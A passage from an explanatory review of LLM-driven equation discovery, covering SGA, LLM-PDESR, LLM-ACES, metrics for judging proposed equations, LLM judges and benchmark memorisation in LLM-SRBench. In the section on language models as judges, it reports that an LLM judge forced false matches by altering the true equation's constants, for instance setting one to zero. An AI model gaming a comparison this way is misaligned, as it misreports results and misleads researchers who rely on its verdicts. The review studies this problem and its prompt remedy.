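SGA beats the other LLM methods by a factor of more than 1,000 on every task, but almost all of that lead comes from its inner fitting step. The other methods have no such step, so their constants come straight from the LLM. When the team removed the step from SGA, its loss on task (a) rose from 0.000052 to 90.2, and it did slightly worse than OPRO on task (b) and than FunSearch on task (c). LLM-SR depended on its optimiser in the same way. A fairer test of SGA's outer search would give the other methods the same simulator-based fitting, or replace the LLM with a conventional search such as genetic programming.

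The outer search does help. Running SGA for 20 rounds instead of five reduced the loss on task (b) from 0.21 to 0.0004 and on task (c) from 0.060 to 0.0025. The cautious samples helped most on task (a). On task (b), far more of the proposed laws failed to run without them.

To check whether GPT-4 was just recalling textbook laws, the team invented a material by mixing the laws from tasks (b), (c) and (d) in proportions of 50%, 30% and 20%. SGA reached a loss of 0.0013, while FunSearch, Eureka and OPRO had losses between 89 and 105. SGA can therefore match the motion of a material that has no textbook law. The gap is again large because the other three methods lack inner fitting, so it is weak evidence of how much each method relies on memory.

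The team also turned task (a) into an ordinary regression problem by giving the true stresses to 17 other programs. SGA had an R² of 0.9990, only slightly above the 0.9988 of Operon, a conventional genetic-programming system. (The paper's appendix gives Operon 0.9968.) SGA apparently still had to work from the motion, which is harder, but if someone has measured the stress, a conventional program can do nearly as well without an LLM. Shojaee and colleagues found that SGA did poorly on ordinary regression problems written for LLMs, rarely recovering the right form.

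### A matching motion can come from the wrong law

The appendix gives the laws that SGA found. The law for the fluid keeps each particle's change of volume and discards its change of shape, which makes physical sense because a fluid resists compression but not a slow change of shape.

The law for task (b) is much less convincing. The target was a von Mises material, the standard model of a metal. Such a material deforms permanently only when the shear stress passes a threshold, and its volume stays constant as it deforms. SGA's law has no threshold, and its correction to F is proportional to tanh(J − 1), where J is the current volume divided by the original volume. The correction is therefore zero whenever the volume is unchanged, so the law has no plastic effect in pure shear, where a von Mises material would yield. It reduced the loss from the hundreds to 0.21 on one recorded motion, but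 there is no reason to expect it to work for a different one.

SGA's law for task (a) has another problem. Its stress has two parts, one for changes of volume and one for changes of shape. A comment in the code describes multiplying the whole stress by the transpose of F, but the code multiplies only the shape part. The resulting stress matrix is generally not symmetric, though conservation of angular momentum requires it to be. The error is easy to miss because F is close to the identity matrix when deformations are small. Ma and colleagues list the difficulty of interpreting the LLM's code as a limitation.

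*LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (Tacke, Busch and colleagues, 2026) uses one LLM to write material models and another to inspect them against nine physical requirements, including a symmetric stress. The material models contain small neural networks instead of short formulas. Adding the inspector raised the share that passed numerical tests of all nine requirements from 90% to 95% with Claude Opus 4.7, and from 47% to 60% with Kimi K2.5. The inspector still missed many faults in the material models Kimi K2.5 wrote, so the numerical tests remain necessary.

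Domain knowledge in the prompt helps too. In *Constitutive scientific generative agent (CSGA)*, a version of SGA with materials theory in its prompts clearly outperformed the original on three stress–strain problems, but neural networks designed by specialists were still the most accurate overall.

### Costs and requirements of simulation

Each SGA task cost about $10 in GPT-4 fees in 2024. The fee per token has fallen steeply since then, but every candidate also needs many simulations. The inner search needs derivatives of both the simulator and the LLM's code. Ma and colleagues suggest derivative-free optimisers as an alternative, since most laws have only a few constants.

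Many existing simulators can't supply those derivatives. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient-aware AI agents for autonomous turbulence model discovery via differentiable CFD* that most production software for fluid flow is not differentiable. Even with differentiable software, turbulence is difficult because it is chaotic, which means that small changes grow. In the falling-body example, each step multiplies the existing sensitivity by a number slightly below 1, so the influence of early steps fades. If the factor were 1.01 instead, the sensitivity would grow by a factor of about 10²¹ over 5,000 steps, and the derivative would be useless for choosing a better constant.

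Liu and colleagues deal with this by simulating the whole period but computing derivatives only through its last part, which biases the derivatives but keeps them small enough to use. In their system, LLM agents propose turbulence models, write the code and decide whether to run a model once, compute its sensitivities or train it fully. With gradient-based training, the agents recovered known coefficients that they could not recover by running simulations alone on the same budget. Liu and colleagues tested the system on three standard flow problems with known reference solutions.

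The simulator also has to be right. The fitting adjusts a law until the whole simulation matches the data, so the law can compensate for a coarse grid or a missing force. SGA's target motions were simulated, so its tests don't show how serious this would be with a real material. *VisionLaw* works from video, which is closer to real data. It renders the simulated object as images and compares them with the video. Reconstructing the object's shape adds another source of error. On six synthetic scenes, its average error in particle positions was 1.65, against 2.86 for the best earlier method, a neural network. Lin and colleagues also tested it on real footage.

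Simulation is a useful test even when direct measurements exist. *Engineering-Oriented Symbolic Regression* (2026) describes material laws that fit laboratory curves perfectly but make an engineering simulation fail at once. One cause is false softening, where the formula predicts that the material gets weaker as it stretches, although the real material doesn't. The paper's remedy is to penalise unstable laws during fitting. Lou and colleagues propose making solvability a standard criterion for judging any discovered differential equation, alongside accuracy, brevity and consistency with physics.

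### Fitting partial differential equations without simulating them

A *partial differential equation*, or PDE, describes a quantity that varies in both space and time. For example, the temperature u along a metal rod obeys uₜ = k·uₓₓ, where uₜ is the rate of change in time and uₓₓ is the curvature of the temperature profile. Simulating every candidate PDE takes a lot of computation, so the usual shortcut is to estimate the derivatives from the data and check whether the two sides of the equation agree. But estimating derivatives again magnifies the noise in the data.

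Du, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PDESR*, reduce the noise in two ways. They fit smooth curves called quintic splines to the data and differentiate those. Then, instead of comparing the two sides of the equation at each point, they compare weighted averages over short overlapping stretches of space, or subdomains:

Rᵢ(t; θ) = ∫ (uₜ − ûₜ)·φᵢ(x) dx

Here uₜ is the rate of change estimated from the data, ûₜ is the candidate's prediction with constants θ, and φᵢ is a smooth bump that equals 1 at the centre of subdomain i and falls to 0 at its edges. Rᵢ is called a *weighted residual*. Random errors of opposite sign largely cancel in the integral, but the error from a missing term usually keeps the same sign across a short stretch, so it does not cancel. With 100 data points in a subdomain, the weighted average reduces independent errors to about 14% of their original size and leaves a constant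 error unchanged.

The rest of the loop resembles LLM-SR, with BFGS minimising the mean squared residual. Each new prompt includes three of the best equations so far: the most accurate, the shortest and one in between. At the end, LLM-PDESR picks the shortest equation whose error is within ten times the lowest.

The system recovered every equation in a test on 23 known PDEs with noise-free data. Its success rate fell to 70% when Du and colleagues replaced the splines with ordinary finite differences, and to 61% when they scored the equations point by point. So the numerical treatment of the data has a large effect even when the LLM's role stays the same.

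They also wrote five new equations. LLM-PDESR recovered two exactly and at least half the terms of two more, while four programs without an LLM recovered none. However, the prompts gave the LLM strong hints. One of the two exact successes was

uₜ = 0.1·uₓₓ − u/(0.5 + u) + exp(−x²)

and its prompt described diffusion "from a localized Gaussian source with Michaelis-Menten absorption". That phrase names all three terms: uₓₓ is diffusion, exp(−x²) is a Gaussian and u/(0.5 + u) is the Michaelis–Menten formula from biochemistry. The other programs had only the numbers.

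On real wind data from the North Pacific, LLM-PDESR produced a pair of equations with 14 constants and an R² of 0.76. Equations of the same form had an R² between 0.59 and 0.73 in other regions and months, but the team refitted all 14 constants each time, so this is weak evidence for a general law.

*Hypothesize, Evaluate, Refine* (2026) uses a more demanding check for PDEs whose coefficients vary from place to place. The system observes the responses to two disturbances and tests whether a law learned from either response also accounts for the other.

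### Using simulations to choose the next experiment

A film that starts after the falling body has reached its final speed can't distinguish the two drag laws, however long it runs. It would be better to throw the body downwards at 20 m/s. After half a second, the quadratic law predicts 12.7 m/s and the linear law 16.1 m/s. This gap is five times as large as it would be half a second after dropping the body from rest. Simulating both laws from several starting speeds would show this before anyone ran the experiment.

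LLM-ACES automates this choice for systems of ordinary differential equations, which describe change over time only. As Abhyankar, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLM-ACES*, it works in a closed loop:

1. An LLM proposes up to three sets of mathematical operations, such as {+, ×, sin}.
2. PySR searches for the best equations within each set.
3. LLM-ACES simulates the resulting candidates from various starting points and measures how far apart their paths are.
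4. It requests new data from the starting point with the largest disagreement, adds them to the dataset and starts the next round.

For candidates i and j, the disagreement from a starting point u₀ is

Dᵢⱼ(u₀) = ‖τᵢ − τⱼ‖² / (L·d·‖τ̄‖² + ε)

where τᵢ and τⱼ are the simulated paths, τ̄ is the average path, L is the number of time steps, d is the number of variables and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The score for a starting point is the median over all pairs. If two predicted paths are far apart, the true path can't be close to both, so the new data will count against at least one candidate.

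LLM-ACES was tested on 122 known systems, with variable names hidden to make it harder for the LLM to recall the equations. On the 63 systems in the ODEBench set, it reached 71% symbolic accuracy with GPT-4o-mini. PySR reached 19% with data from a single starting point, and 62% when a statistical model of its errors chose additional starting points. Most of the improvement over ordinary PySR therefore came from better data, not from the LLM.

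A smaller test on 30 systems compared the full method with versions that each changed one part. The full method recovered 26 systems. It recovered 23 when a simple automatic rule replaced the LLM, and also 23 when new starting points were chosen at random. With one run per system, a difference of three could easily be due to chance.

LLM-ACES also must be able to start the system from any state it selects. In these tests, a simulator of the true equations generated each new path on request. A laboratory can sometimes do the same at a higher cost, but an astronomer can't move a planet to a more informative starting position.

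## How do researchers decide whether a proposed equation is right?

Suppose the data come from y = sin x, with x between 0 and 1, and a search returns y = x − x³/6. These are the first two terms of the sine's Taylor series, so the formula is very accurate on this range but has the wrong form. The table shows how it scores on the usual tests, ordered roughly from loosest to strictest.

| Test | What it measures | Result for x − x³/6 |
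|---|---|---|
| Fit to the training data | Mean squared error, (1/n)Σ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)², on the fitted points | 0.000006 |
| In-range error | NMSE on new points from 0 to 1 | 0.0001 |
| Out-of-range error | NMSE on points from 1 to 4 | 14 |
| Numeric accuracy at 1% | Whether every in-range prediction is within 1% | Pass (worst error 0.97%) |
| Numeric accuracy at 0.1% | Whether every in-range prediction is within 0.1% | Fail (only 58% of points are) |
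| Symbolic accuracy | Whether the form matches the true one | Fail |

These figures assume many evenly spaced points without noise.

### Tests of prediction

A close fit to the training data is weak evidence that an equation is right, as the quadratic for the planets showed. Testing on new points from the same range can reveal a curve that wiggles between the old ones, but it can't distinguish a good approximation from the true law. For example, refitting the two constants in x − x³/6, an approximation of sin x, gives 0.998x − 0.158x³ and lowers the in-range NMSE to about 0.0000015. At x = 4, however, the refitted formula gives −6.1 and the original gives −6.67, while sin x is −0.76.

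An out-of-range test catches this error only if it extends the range in the right direction. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of x² and x² + log x, which slightly noisy data can't separate when x is large. At x = 100 they differ by 0.05%. At x = 0.1 their values are 0.01 and −2.29, so a single measurement there would tell them apart.

*Think like a Scientist* (2026) points out that when an equation describes change, a small error in the rate can build up over time. Suppose a population x grows at a rate of 0.1x and the proposed law is 0.101x. The proposed rate is only 1% too high for any given x, but after 100 time units the simulated population is 10.5% too high.

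Few papers run all of these tests. *On the post-hoc Evaluation of PDE Discovery* (Mathevon, Cherfaoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 methods for discovering equations, mostly differential equations, and found at least 40 different metrics. Most papers measured prediction error, recovery of the known equation or both. Only seven covered more than two of the five qualities on the review's list, which also includes simplicity, physical consistency and extrapolation to new conditions. In the review's own experiments, ranking equations by extrapolation or physical consistency could completely reverse their ranking by prediction or recovery.

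### Numeric accuracy at a threshold

NMSE works well for one problem, but a single very bad equation can dominate its average over many. R² barely separates systems, because almost all of them score close to 1. Xia, Sun and Liu (2025) compared SR-Scientist, an agent that analyses the data with its own code, with two other LLM-based systems, LLM-SR and LaSR. With the same language model, the average R² was 0.998 for SR-Scientist, 0.998 for LLM-SR and 0.991 for LaSR, but they solved 49%, 41% and 12% of problems to within 1%, respectively.

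That share is the *numeric accuracy*. In Shojaee and colleagues' LLM-SRBench, a problem counts as solved at tolerance τ if

maxᵢ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ| / |yᵢ| ≤ τ

so one bad test point is enough to fail. Other papers use the same name for different rules. Xia and colleagues drop the worst 5% of the predictions first. Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, require more than 95% of the points to pass, which is nearly the same. *L2G-SR* (2026) also drops the worst 5%, and does so for its NMSE as well. *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026) reports the fraction of individual predictions within 10%, with no pass or fail for the problem as a whole. At a tolerance of 0.1%, the cubic formula for the sine would score 0 under the first three rules and 58% under a rule of this last kind. Numbers from different papers are therefore often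 not comparable, even when the threshold is the same.

Researchers drop some points because relative error becomes very large where the true value is near zero. For example, if the true function is sin x over a full cycle and the formula predicts sin x + 0.001, the NMSE is 0.000002, but the prediction is more than 1% off wherever sin x is between −0.1 and 0.1. That is 6.4% of the points, so this nearly perfect formula fails a 1% tolerance even after the worst 5% of points are dropped.

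### Comparing the forms

To measure *symbolic accuracy*, researchers must decide whether two equations have the same form. Comparing their text is not enough, because x(x + 1) and x² + x are the same function.

One approach is computer algebra. Kahlmeyer and colleagues count a formula f̂ as a recovery of the true formula f if

f − f̂ = c₀  or  f / f̂ = c₁

for some constants c₀ and c₁, with c₁ not zero. By this rule sin x + 0.001 is a success. The program SymPy tries to simplify the difference or ratio to a constant, but no algorithm can decide equivalence for all formulas, so SymPy will sometimes reject a correct answer. The team therefore also compared the formulas at 1,000 random points. The two checks gave the same results, and the benchmark now uses only the numerical one, which is much faster.

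This rule is strict about the other constants. It rejects 2.001x² + x when the true formula is 2x² + x, although the form is right and the error could come from noise. Most work with LLMs therefore replaces the fitted numbers with free constants and checks whether any values of them would turn the proposed equation into the true one. The cubic fails this test because no values of c₁ and c₂ make c₁x + c₂x³ equal to sin x.

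Free constants also make the test lenient by letting a proposal match a law with fewer terms. For example, a·sin x + b·x² matches sin x because b could be zero, even if the fit gave b another value. Yao and colleagues accept such matches and say that their score shows only that a form can represent the true law. They also treat a fitted exponent such as 0.49 as a free constant, whereas Abhyankar and colleagues keep exponents fixed.

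Other measures give partial credit. The *Jaccard index* is the number of distinct sub-expressions that two formulas share, divided by the number of distinct sub-expressions across both. Suppose the true formula is sin x and the proposed one is x − x³/6. The first contains x and sin x, while the second contains x, 3, x³, 6, x³/6 and the whole expression. They share only x, so the index is 1/7, or 0.14. *Tree edit distance* counts the changes needed to turn one formula's tree into the other's, which is six in this example. Kahlmeyer and colleagues divide that count by the total number of nodes in both trees, which gives 6/9, or 0.67, where 0 means the formulas are identical. *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* (2022), which proposed the measure for this purpose, divides by the size of the true formula alone and caps the result at 1, so the cubic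 gets the worst possible score.

Scores that give partial credit, such as the Jaccard index, can favour formulas just because they are short. On ERBench's secret test set, neither plain linear regression nor Operon recovered any equations, but linear regression had a Jaccard index of 0.25 and Operon had 0.13. PySR recovered 29% of the equations and had an index of 0.49.

### Language models as judges

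LLM-based systems often write their equations as programs with intermediate variables and branches, which computer algebra handles badly. Shojaee and colleagues instead used GPT-4o to judge whether a proposed equation is equivalent to the known one. Their software first removes comments and replaces constants with placeholders, then GPT-4o writes out its reasoning and answers yes or no. It agreed with human evaluators on 123 of 130 sampled problems (94.6%).

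A judge's high rate of agreement with humans can be misleading, because most proposed equations are wrong. In a sample where 6% were right, a judge that always answered no would agree with humans 94% of the time. It would be more useful to know how often humans agree when the judge says an equation is right.

Saveliev and colleagues, who used GPT-5 as their judge, describe cases where an LLM judge forced a false match by changing the constants of the true equation, for instance to zero. If the true law is sin t − 0.5v³ and the proposal is a·sin t, setting the 0.5 to zero makes them agree. The researchers added an instruction to the prompt not to do this.

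Abhyankar and colleagues instruct Claude Opus 4.6 to compare two equations by expanding and collecting their terms, replacing the coefficients with generic constants, and checking whether the terms match. The model may use an identity such as log(xy) = log x + log y only where it holds for the data. Its verdicts matched a manual review in 98.4% of the comparisons. In *Think like a Scientist*, by contrast, GPT-4o-mini accepts only small differences in the coefficients, and in *Finetuning Large Language Model as an Effective Symbolic Regressor* (2025), GPT-4o gives a score between 0 and 1.

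Repeating the judgment shows which cases are doubtful. Xia and colleagues have the open model GPT-OSS-120B judge each pair ten times. In a pilot study of 121 cases, its unanimous verdicts matched human ones 98.3% of the time, so the researchers accept unanimous verdicts and have people decide the split ones. Yao and colleagues use the same model and prompt but count every split vote as a failure. Of their 4,128 pairs, 445 were unanimously yes, 2,870 unanimously no and 813 split. By their rule, 11% of the equations are correct. Counting split votes as successes would raise that to 30%.

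The protocol may partly explain why LLM-SR's scores dropped. On LSR-Synth, the part of LLM-SRBench that adds invented terms to familiar equations, Shojaee and colleagues' results for LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini average about 14% symbolic accuracy. Under the ten-vote protocol with human settlement, Xia and colleagues found about 5% with three newer models, and Li and colleagues found about 4% with two others. The language models also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the judge's effect.

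Combining methods would reduce reliance on an LLM judge. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) checks mathematics answers with computer algebra first and sends only the rejected ones to three different LLMs, which decide by majority vote.

### Penalties for complexity

On a real problem there is no true equation to compare with, so researchers weigh a formula's fit against its complexity. The simplest way is to plot the lowest error found at each formula length and pick the "elbow", the point after which longer formulas reduce the error only a little. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo object that this requires three arbitrary choices: how to measure error, how to measure complexity, and where the elbow is.

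They prefer to calculate how probable each formula m is, given the data D. This is equivalent to finding the shortest *description length*,

L = −log p(D | m) − log p(m)

The second term is the cost of stating the formula and the first is the cost of stating the data once the formula is known. The quantity p(D | m) is the *Bayesian evidence*. It averages the fit over all plausible values of the constants instead of using only the best ones, so a formula that fits well only with finely tuned constants scores lower. An approximation known as the Bayesian information criterion gives

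L ≈ (N/2)·log(MSE) + (k/2)·log N − log p(m) + a constant

where N is the number of data points, k the number of constants in the formula and MSE the mean squared error after fitting. The logarithms are natural ones.

As a small example, we compare the candidates a·x and a·sin(bx) on 100 noisy measurements of sin x for x between 0 and 1. We assume that each symbol in a formula is one of eight equally likely symbols, so n symbols have a code length of n·log 8. The table uses the expected errors for noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.1.

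| Part of L | a·x, noise 0.05 | a·sin(bx), noise 0.05 | a·x, noise 0.1 | a·sin(bx), noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | −289.3 | −299.6 | −227.5 | −230.3 |
| Constants | 2.3 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Length | 6.2 | 12.5 | 6.2 | 12.5 |
| Total | −280.8 | −282.5 | −219.0 | −213.2 |

The equation with the lower total is preferred, and the exponential of the difference between the totals gives the odds in its favor. With the smaller noise, the odds favor the sine by about 5 to 1. With the larger noise, they favor the straight line by about 320 to 1, because the data no longer show enough curvature to justify a longer formula. With 1,000 points at that noise level, the odds would strongly favor the sine.

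The cubic x·(a + b·x·x) has two constants, like the sine, and fits these data equally well, but it has nine symbols instead of six. The odds therefore favor the sine by 8³, or 512 to 1. Nearly all of that preference comes from the way we penalized symbols. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo instead base the penalty for each operation on its frequency in a collection of published formulas, which could penalize a sine more than several multiplications. They are right that the assumptions are at least explicit, and that enough data will eventually outweigh them. But with noise of 0.05, it would take nearly 60,000 measurements in this range to shift the odds between the sine and the cubic by even a factor of three.

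### What noise does to the tests

If the test data are noisy, even the true law gets a poor score. With noise of 0.05 in the sine example, the true law's NMSE is about 0.04 instead of 0, and only about 7% of the measurements lie within 1% of its predictions. An equation with a lower error than the true law on the training points has started to fit the noise. A benchmark can avoid penalising correct equations by adding noise only to the training data, as Xia and colleagues did. Numeric accuracy still fell for every system they tested as the noise increased.

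Noise in the data causes errors in the fitted constants, which can make predictions wrong outside the range of the data. If the true equation is sin x and the fitted frequency is 1% too high, the fitted curve, sin(1.01x), is one radian out of phase by x = 100. Symbolic accuracy with free constants doesn't measure that error, but noise also leads searches to equations of the wrong form. Kahlmeyer and colleagues found that PySR's recovery rate on the Feynman equations fell steadily as noise rose, although complexity had a larger effect. PySR recovered nearly all equations with up to three operations and almost none with more than 13.

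Noise can lead to formulas that are too simple as well as too complicated. In Guimerà and Sales-Pardo's straight-line test, where PySR overfitted, their Bayesian program sometimes returned a formula simpler than the true line. This hardly affected its predictions, since the error was tiny compared with the noise, but it would have misled someone who wanted to know whether y depends on x at all.

### The gap between prediction and form

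On LSR-Synth, the same systems score very differently on numeric and symbolic tests. All rows come from Xia and colleagues except the last, which is a search by Yao and colleagues through a fixed dictionary of terms, without an LLM.

| System | Within 1% | Within 0.1% | Right form |
|---|---|---|---|
| uDSR | 29.5% | 12.4% | 0.8% |
| PySR | 29.5% | 14.5% | 4.7% |
| LLM-SR, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 41.1% | 18.1% | 5.4% |
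| SR-Scientist, GLM-4.5-Air | 48.3% | 25.1% | 7.8% |
| SR-Scientist, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.1% | 24.6% | 7.0% |
| SR-Scientist, GPT-OSS-120B | 63.6% | 49.4% | 7.0% |
| Fixed dictionary | 77.7% | 62.6% | 19.8% |

At its best, SR-Scientist found numerically accurate equations for about 82 of the 129 problems (63.6%), but equations with the correct form for only nine (7.0% symbolic accuracy). So roughly nine in ten of its accurate equations had the wrong form. Switching from Qwen3-Coder to GPT-OSS doubled the share of problems solved to within 0.1% but did not change the symbolic accuracy.

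Yao and colleagues also applied a much stricter numeric test, requiring an NMSE below 0.00000001 both in and out of range, which narrowed the gap between numeric and symbolic accuracy but didn't close it. The fixed-dictionary search passed on 39.5% of the problems, still twice its symbolic accuracy, though their rule on split votes probably accounts for some of the difference.

Shojaee and colleagues found that systems with higher symbolic accuracy tend to predict better out of range. This supports using out-of-range tests to compare systems, but it doesn't show that any particular equation is right. Kahlmeyer and colleagues argue that the most credible tool for finding unknown laws is the one that most reliably recovers known ones. *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* leaves exact recovery out of its scores, because in real research the correct equation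 isn't known in advance, and different formulas can predict almost the same values. The two positions are compatible, since recovery rates help show how far to trust a method, while a new equation has to be judged on its own predictions, brevity and physical sense.

Different equations can pass the same numeric test. Over a short range, one smooth function can approximate another, as a cubic approximates a sine. Similarly, LLM-SR's solution to Oscillation 2 uses 5(1 − exp(x)) in place of −5x·exp(0.5x). An equation can also pass with a wrong or missing term if that term contributes less than the test's tolerance.

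Data from a single motion add a further ambiguity, because all the inputs are then functions of time. LSR-Synth's oscillator problems have this weakness, because the data for each problem come from one simulated motion and the out-of-range test uses the final stretch of that motion. For example, a frictionless spring released at x = 1 moves as x = cos t, so the laws "acceleration = −x" and "acceleration = −cos t" agree at every moment, however long the recording. Only the first law describes the spring, because if it were released from x = 2, its initial acceleration would be −2, while the second law would still predict −1.

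## Is the model discovering the equation or remembering it?

An equation can pass every test in the previous section even if the data played almost no part in finding it. Like Kepler's law for the planets, Newton's law of gravitation can be recalled from the column names alone. Given inputs named m₁, m₂ and r and an output named F, an LLM can write F = G·m₁·m₂/r² and leave only G for the optimiser to fit. The equation is correct, but it is weak evidence of how well the system would do with a law that no textbook contains.

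If the prompt describes "the gravitational force between two masses", an LLM can recall the whole formula from its training text. Without a description, the names m₁, m₂ and r, or units of kilograms, metres and newtons, may be enough to trigger the same recall. The model can also use background knowledge as a physicist would, reasoning that the force should be zero when either mass is zero, stay the same if the masses are swapped, and weaken with distance. This suggests F = m₁·m₂·h(r), where h is some decreasing function to be found from the data.

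If gravity fell off as 1/r³, an LLM that reproduced the textbook law would still propose 1/r² and fit the data badly, while one that used background knowledge could find the new exponent. Most of the early evidence on memorisation is less direct than a test of this kind.

### Fast answers and low perplexity

Shojaee and colleagues noticed the problem while testing LLM-SR. With GPT-3.5, the system reached low errors on the Feynman equations in fewer than 20 rounds, and often on the first attempt. One prompt described the interference of two light waves and named the two intensities and the phase difference δ. The true formula is

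I = I₁ + I₂ + 2√(I₁I₂)·cos δ

GPT-3.5 returned `params[0]*np.sqrt(I1*I2)*np.cos(delta) + params[1]*I1 + params[2]*I2 + params[3]`. This is the correct formula plus an extra constant, `params[3]`, which the optimiser can set to zero. Because LLM-SR's prompts contain no measurements, the form of the model's first answer can't depend on the data. The model must have either recalled the formula or worked it out from the physics of waves.

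The team also measured *perplexity*, which shows how predictable a text is to a language model. For a formula made of N fragments x₁ to x_N,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N)·Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability that the model gives to each fragment after reading the description and the earlier fragments. If a formula has three fragments with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, its perplexity is 1.16. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, it is 3.8. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model was certain of every fragment in advance. Using Mixtral, the team found a clearly lower median perplexity for the true Feynman equations than for their own oscillator and bacteria equations.

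Both findings fit memorisation, but the equations' differing complexity could also explain them. Many Feynman equations are short and use common combinations of symbols, while the bacteria equation contains a hyperbolic tangent divided by a quartic polynomial, which would be harder to predict even for a model that had memorised nothing. Short formulas are also quick to find by trial, as Merler and colleagues found when an LLM proposed formulas without seeing any data.

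In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison between Feynman equations rearranged into less familiar forms and originals of similar length. Averaged over all the systems and LLMs tested, the rearranged equations were considerably harder at every length, so length can't explain the whole gap. Some of it could still come from the fitting, since rearranging an equation often introduces divisions and square roots.

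### What happens without the names

Abhyankar and colleagues tested whether the open model Qwen3-32B relied on recall. They ran it for 100 rounds on each problem. In each round, the model received the best equation so far and its NMSE, and proposed new candidates. It exactly recovered 31 of 120 Feynman equations (26%) and 17 of the 63 systems in ODEBench (27%). When the team replaced the names of the ODEBench systems and variables with labels such as x₀ and x₁ and removed all scientific vocabulary from the prompts, the model recovered only 2 of the 63 systems.

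The team reads the 31 and the 17 as signs of recall, but the model also had feedback from the data. Over 100 rounds, it could use the NMSE, which is calculated from the data, to drop bad guesses and improve on near misses. The model received the same kind of feedback both times, so the fall from 17 to 2 is more informative and shows that most of the successes depended on the names.

That still leaves open how the names helped. One ODEBench system has the name "Population growth with carrying capacity" and the equation

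dx/dt = 0.79x·(1 − x/74.3)

Any population biologist who read that name would start from the same form of equation, but would need data to find the constants 0.79 and 74.3. The number of equations a model recovers can't distinguish using background knowledge in this way from reciting the benchmark, which is what a model would be doing if it wrote 74.3 without any data.

The error curves in this experiment also give reason to doubt that a fast drop in error is a sign of recall. With names, the error became extremely small within a few rounds on both sets of problems, yet the model exactly recovered only about a quarter of the equations, so many of its quick, close fits must have had the wrong form. Without names, the error levelled off at around 0.0001, which is still a close fit, so hiding the names harmed the equations' form more than their predictions.

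A stronger search can make up for missing names. LLM-ACES, using GPT-4o-mini, recovered the complete set of equations for 38 of the same 63 anonymous systems, though much of that success is due to PySR and the newly requested data.

Invented equations give cleaner evidence that variable names can help even when the model can't recall the equation. The exact combination of forces in Oscillation 1 is new, so GPT-3.5 could not have read its equation anywhere. But when Shojaee and colleagues removed the description of the problem and its variables, which identified x as a position and v as a velocity, LLM-SR's in-range error rose from 0.0000005 to 0.0001 and its out-of-range error from 0.0005 to 0.0029.

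### How LLM-SRBench tries to prevent recall

LLM-SRBench keeps the names and descriptions and changes the equations instead. It has 239 problems in two parts, LSR-Transform and LSR-Synth.

LSR-Transform contains 111 rearranged Feynman equations. One of the originals gives the mean energy stored in an oscillator,

E = ¼·m·x²·(ω² + ω₀²)

where m is the mass, x the amplitude, ω the driving frequency and ω₀ the natural frequency. Shojaee and colleagues choose an input, here m, to become the new output. The computer algebra program SymPy then solves for it:

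m = 4E / (x²·(ω² + ω₀²))

The data stay the same, except that the columns for E and m swap roles, so E becomes an input and m the output. For example, a row with E = 4.7, ω = 1.2, ω₀ = 2.3 and x = 1.5 gives m = 18.8/15.14 = 1.24. GPT-4o rewrites the description to ask for the mass needed to store a given energy. If the new formula contains a square root or a denominator, the team also removes any rows where it would be undefined.

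The 100 original equations produced 471 candidates of this kind. SymPy could not solve 53 of them, and the team dropped another 307 that were much longer than the originals, because it wanted problems that were unfamiliar but not long. The team also reports excluding problems that Llama 3.1 8B could solve without data. But the first two filters account for the whole drop from 471 to 111, so the published counts don't show how many problems this third filter removed.

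LSR-Synth has 128 problems: 36 on chemical reaction rates, 24 on population growth, 43 on oscillators and 25 on the stress in materials. (Later papers count 129, and the original physics percentages also fit 44 problems better than 43.) For each topic, GPT-4o listed standard terms from the literature and then invented new ones that seemed plausible. An example for the concentration A of a reacting chemical is

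dA/dt = −kA² − kA·exp(−kₛt) + kₚ·sin(ωA)

The first two terms are standard, and the sine is invented. The standard terms are both negative, so on their own they would make the concentration fall towards zero. With k = 0.2, kₛ = 0.1, kₚ = 0.05 and ω = 5, when A is 0.3 at time 20, the standard terms add up to −0.026 but the sine contributes +0.050, so the concentration rises. In the long run it settles at about 0.45. An LLM can guess the standard terms from the words "reaction rate" and "concentration", but it needs the data to find the sine, because nothing in those words suggests one.

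Each equation then had to be numerically solvable, and GPT-4o judged whether it was novel. The team rejected solutions that diverged, stayed constant or nearly duplicated those of another problem. Finally, two subject experts checked the equations and plots of their data for plausibility.

### The original results

Shojaee and colleagues tested LLM-SR, SGA and LaSR, which combines PySR with an LLM that summarises what good equations have in common. They also included a baseline in which the LLM proposed forms without any information from the data, although an optimiser still fitted the constants. They ran all four with Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, allowing 1,000 LLM calls per problem, and ran PySR on its own for comparison. Each cell below gives symbolic accuracy, then numeric accuracy at 10%, as percentages. For the LLM-based methods, each figure is the best across the three models.

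| Problems | LLM without data | SGA | LaSR | LLM-SR | PySR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSR-Transform | 7 / 6 | 10 / 8 | 13 / 50 | 32 / 40 | 8 / 57 |
| Chemistry | 0 / 14 | 0 / 17 | 3 / 39 | 11 / 67 | 0 / 42 |
| Biology | 0 / 4 | 4 / 13 | 8 / 21 | 25 / 58 | 0 / 25 |
| Physics | 5 / 9 | 5 / 9 | 10 / 32 | 10 / 36 | 5 / 30 |
| Materials | 0 / 0 | 0 / 36 | 28 / 72 | 20 / 88 | 0 / 68 |

LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini had the best symbolic accuracy, finding the right form for 35 of the 111 LSR-Transform problems (31.5%). The paper's introduction gives 28.1% as the best result on LSR-Synth, but that is LaSR's score on the 25 materials problems alone. Across all of LSR-Synth, LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini averaged about 14%. Accuracy depended heavily on the LLM. With GPT-3.5, LLM-SR found the right form for only 11% of the LSR-Transform problems and for none of the LSR-Synth problems in chemistry, biology or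 physics.

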